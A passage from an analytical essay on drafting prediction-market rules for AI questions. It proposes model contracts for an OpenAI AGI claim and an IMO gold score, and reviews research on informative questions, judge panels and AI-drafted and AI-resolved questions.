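1. This contract pays "Yes" if OpenAI publishes a written statement that it has built AGI, or that a named OpenAI system is AGI. The statement must appear on OpenAI's website or in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Otherwise the contract pays "No".
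2. The statement must use "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" and refer to something that already exists. Claims softened by words such as "almost", "basically", "close to" or "AGI-level" do not count.
3. Interviews, speeches and social media posts do not count, whoever makes them. Transcripts and recordings do not count either, even on OpenAI's website.
4. OpenAI may define AGI as it likes, and the claim need not be true.
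5. OpenAI must publish the statement between 00:00 on 1 January and 23:59 on 31 December 2027, UTC. If it withdraws or corrects the claim within 72 hours, the statement does not count.
6. If the website is unavailable, the exchange will use the Internet Archive's copy. If there is no copy, it will use a Reuters or Associated Press report that quotes the claim word for word.
7. Three judges, whom the exchange names before trading opens, decide by majority within 14 days of a claim or of the deadline. They may not trade this contract or work for an AI company.
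8. If another company takes over OpenAI's models, its statements count as OpenAI's. If OpenAI closes without a successor, the contract pays "No". If the judges find that the rules give no answer, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money.
9. After trading opens, the exchange may clarify a rule only if no statement that the change would affect has yet appeared.

Altman's podcast remark, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", is a good first test of these rules. It clearly doesn't count, because he said it in an interview.

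A harder case would be a product page that read, "With this model, the age of AGI begins." It uses the word, appears on OpenAI's website and refers to the present, but it doesn't quite say that the model is AGI, so the judges might well disagree. Another rule could exclude that phrase, but OpenAI's marketers could easily write another ambiguous one. The rewrite limits disputes to OpenAI's formal writing but doesn't eliminate them. In the earlier example of a contract worth 15.5 cents, cutting the chance of a contested case from 30% to 5% would reduce the contribution of such cases to its value from 12 cents to 2.

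### The olympiad medal, rewritten

Polymarket opened its 2026 olympiad contract with two prizes as its sources. It could have used these rules instead.

*Will an AI system reach the gold-medal score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad?*

1. This contract pays "Yes" if one AI system's solutions to the six problems earn at least the score that the IMO sets for a student's gold medal. The system need not win a medal or prize, and its developer need not release it.
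2. Once the system has received the problems, nobody may give it hints, rewrite the problems or choose among its answers. It may make many attempts and choose among them itself. It may not use the internet.
3. The system has 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, or whatever limit the IMO sets for AI entrants. It may use any amount of computing power.
4. Solutions may be in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.
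5. A score counts if the IMO confirms it. If the IMO has not marked the solutions, the developer must publish them in full, and three experienced olympiad graders whom the exchange chooses will mark them. The middle of their three totals counts. The developer's own marks do not.
6. The system must finish by 23:59 UTC on 31 July 2026. The IMO's confirmation or the full solutions must appear by 31 August.
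7. The developer must state in writing that it followed rules 2 and 3. The exchange accepts this statement unless the IMO or the developer later contradicts it.
8. Exchange staff who do not trade this contract decide the outcome by 30 September. If the IMO cancels the contest or sets no gold threshold, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money.
9. The exchange may not change these rules after the first day of the contest.

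If a company repeated what OpenAI did in 2025, with a private model and graders of its own choosing, the exchange's graders would have to mark the proofs again, but the model could stay private. The rules use the middle of three totals because, for a score right at the threshold, a single lost point would turn "Yes" into "No".

The paper on Gemini 2.5 Pro is the other awkward case. A similar result in 2026 would not count, because the researchers gave the model hints. Sampling 20 solutions would be allowed if the system picked its own answer.

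A market with these rules would probably have resolved to "Yes" after the perfect scores of July 2026. The rules' weak point is their reliance on the developer's written statement, since even the IMO may be unable to check whether people helped. An exchange could instead allow human help and count any score the IMO confirms. That would be easier to verify, but it would show less about what AI can do alone.

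### Exact questions that miss the point

Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but tournament questions have to be about something like Spanish bond yields, and a single yield is weak evidence about the eurozone. The rewritten AGI contract has the same problem. Altman could declare on live television that OpenAI had built AGI, and the contract would still resolve to "No" if the company's website did not repeat the claim.

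*Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a technical question can miss the uncertainty its writer cared about. Kalshi's any-company contract is vulnerable to both, because an obscure start-up could trigger the payout with a press release.

Exact questions are not all equally irrelevant, though. One way to compare them is to calculate how far the answer would be expected to change someone's mind. Let u be a person's current probability for the thing they care about, and let u₁ and u₀ be their probabilities after learning that the question resolved "Yes" or "No". The expected squared change, as a share of the largest possible, is

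[P(Yes)(u₁ − u)² + P(No)(u₀ − u)²] / [u(1 − u)].

Suppose Ann gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2030. One possible question is whether OpenAI will publish a claim to AGI, which she thinks has a 40% chance of happening if AI can do those jobs and 15% if it can't. A "Yes" would raise her estimate to 40%, a "No" would lower it to 15%, and the question scores 6%. Another is whether an AI will complete half of a random sample of freelance office projects to the clients' satisfaction, for which her two probabilities are 70% and 10%. A "Yes" would raise her estimate to 64%, a "No" would lower it to 8%, and the question scores 34%. Both questions can have exact rules, but the second is more than five times as informative.

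In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a related measure to look for better questions about AI risk. They asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each result would change their own estimates. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

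A popular question on whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14% of the maximum, while one of the new questions scored 3.55%. The new question asked whether AI systems would, among other things, freeze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These thresholds are exact, but someone would still have to establish that AI systems were responsible.

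The gain took a lot of work, including more than 20 interviews. The scores also rest on eight people's guesses about how they would react, which McCaslin and colleagues can't begin to check until the questions resolve. A trader who wants to know when AI will replace office workers might rank the questions quite differently.

### Several indicators instead of one

Tetlock's remedy was to ask a cluster of small questions that together bear on a large one. To judge whether China was becoming more aggressive, forecasters could predict naval clashes, fishing disputes, drone sales and defence spending. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each event might have its own local cause, so together they might not show that China was becoming more aggressive. Tetlock agreed that the answers would not prove either view, but thought they should still shift the debate towards one side.

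The Forecasting Research Institute has built clusters like this for AI. Its panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). One round of the survey studied the idea, held by some experts, that AI will speed up its own development until its abilities grow explosively. That round covered AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large data centres (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

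Metaculus combines the answers to several questions into one number. For its *AGI Readiness Index*, participants at a November 2024 workshop assumed AGI would arrive in 2030, proposed questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then, and narrowed the list to eight. The index runs from −100 to 100, and its creator gives each question a weight and a direction. In 2026 Metaculus also listed an AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions on how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030.

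An index covers more of what people mean by "ready for AGI" than a single question can. But its weights are a matter of opinion. Forecasters can be wrong about each component, but no event can show that an index value of −20 was wrong. On an exchange, 21 contracts would also split the little money that one AGI contract attracts.

### Linked and conditional questions

A smaller set of contracts could separate forecasts about the technology from forecasts about the announcement. Ann and Ben, the traders from the earlier example, valued a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI almost equally, although Ann thought AGI was six times as likely as Ben did. If an exchange used a named set of tests to stand for AGI, three contracts would show this difference.

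| Contract | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI system passes the tests by the deadline | 30 cents | 5 cents |
| OpenAI claims AGI by the deadline | 12.5 cents | 12.6 cents |
| Both happen | 9 cents | 4.5 cents |

Dividing the last row by the first gives the chance that OpenAI would claim AGI if it passed the tests, which is 30% for Ann and 90% for Ben. The chance that it would claim AGI if it did not pass is (12.5 − 9)/(100 − 30), or 5%, for Ann and about 8.5% for Ben.

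In a thin market, small pricing errors would spoil this calculation. If prices otherwise matched Ben's beliefs but the first contract traded at 7 cents instead of 5, the implied chance of a claim after a pass would fall from 90% to 64%. Each contract should also repeat the full definition of the tests. Metaculus advises against making one question depend on another through a link, because readers may skip the linked details.

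An exchange could instead offer a conditional contract on whether OpenAI would claim AGI if it passed the tests, and return everyone's money if it didn't pass. The price would give Ann's 30% or Ben's 90% directly. But if the chance of a pass is only 5%, traders who research the question will get nothing for their work 95% of the time.

Conditional questions also seem to attract few people even where no money is involved. Metaculus has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. Those on extreme poverty, US inequality and deaths from infectious disease had 35, 29 and 14 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 for the site's question on the date of weakly general AI.

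### Panels of judges

Some concepts may be impossible to capture in a list of tests, but a contract can instead pay according to the verdict of named people. Tetlock described a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to have forecasters predict whether a panel of Russia experts would consider the country more aggressive at the end of 2016 than in 2015, which avoided the need to define "more aggressive". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended testing how well people predict other forecasters' judgements on subjects that are hard to score objectively.

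A panel question passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would know how the judges will vote, but the meaning of the answer is less obvious. In 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected.

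The expected share of judges who will choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability that a majority will. One forecaster might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose it, and so see almost no chance of a majority. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would give 23% as the expected share. A contract should therefore specify whether it pays a dollar if most judges choose "rapid", or one cent for each percentage point of the panel that does. People can read the price as a probability only under the first rule.

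Panels have other problems. Judges may leave, trade on the outcome, or expect more of AGI as ordinary software improves. An exchange can name substitutes and ban judges from trading, but it can't easily stop them from changing their standards. A panel suits a contract on AGI better than a contract on a benchmark score, where judges would add expense and another source of error.

### Evidence on drafting and automated checks

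Bosse and colleagues used agents to draft and systematically check questions. Some agents read news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions with resolution criteria. Others graded each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. The researchers kept only drafts with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

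Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the machine-written questions were unresolvable, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, based on three annulments in a sample of 100. They put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8%. The comparison only weakly favours the machine-written questions, since the interval just includes 8%. Those questions also ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which gives their sources more time to disappear. None of the machine-written questions' 12 topics was AI.

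Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions, all of which had received top marks from the AI that checked for ambiguity. The forecasters still called 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting.

The agents that resolved the questions made four mistakes in the 100 that the expert checked, and their estimated error rate was 4.9%. Two were wrong answers, and in the other two the agents answered "Yes" or "No" to a question that should have been annulled. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and would have annulled none of the 1,499. Claude Opus 4.5, which broke ties, annulled five. If 3.9% of the questions were really unresolvable, about 58 should have been annulled. An exchange that relied on such a system would get an answer to nearly every badly written question, and traders might never learn that the rules hadn't settled it.

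The accuracy of other systems varies widely. Kota reports that a language-model judge from Chainlink Labs was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency, and that UMA's own bot is right about 90% of the time. Bosse and colleagues got more accurate answers than Kota's own test did. This may be partly because their questions were better drafted, since they kept only those that an AI predicted it could resolve, but they also used newer models with live web access.

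Wen and colleagues' models could barely predict disputes from the rules alone, which is the main evidence against relying on wording. Drafting can still help, but the result suggests that rereading a draft is a poor way to find its gaps. The writer also has to imagine events that might divide traders. A language model could invent 20 such news stories, such as ones about an executive's joke or a retracted press release, and the exchange could rule on each before trading opened.

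None of these studies compared two wordings of the same question, so they can't show how much careful drafting helps. Disputes fell after UMA introduced a whitelist of who could propose outcomes, but this didn't change how the questions were written.

Comparing dispute rates is a slow way to test whether better wording helps. Polymarket's dispute rate is about 0.4%, so even if better rules halved the number of disputes, an experiment would need roughly 12,000 contracts with each style of wording to have a good chance of detecting the change. That is far more technology contracts than Polymarket had listed by March 2026. A quicker experiment would give independent readers the same invented news stories with either the old rules or the new ones, and count how often they disagree about who should be paid. If better wording cut disagreement from 40% of stories to 20%, about 80 stories for each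 version of the rules would usually be enough to show it.
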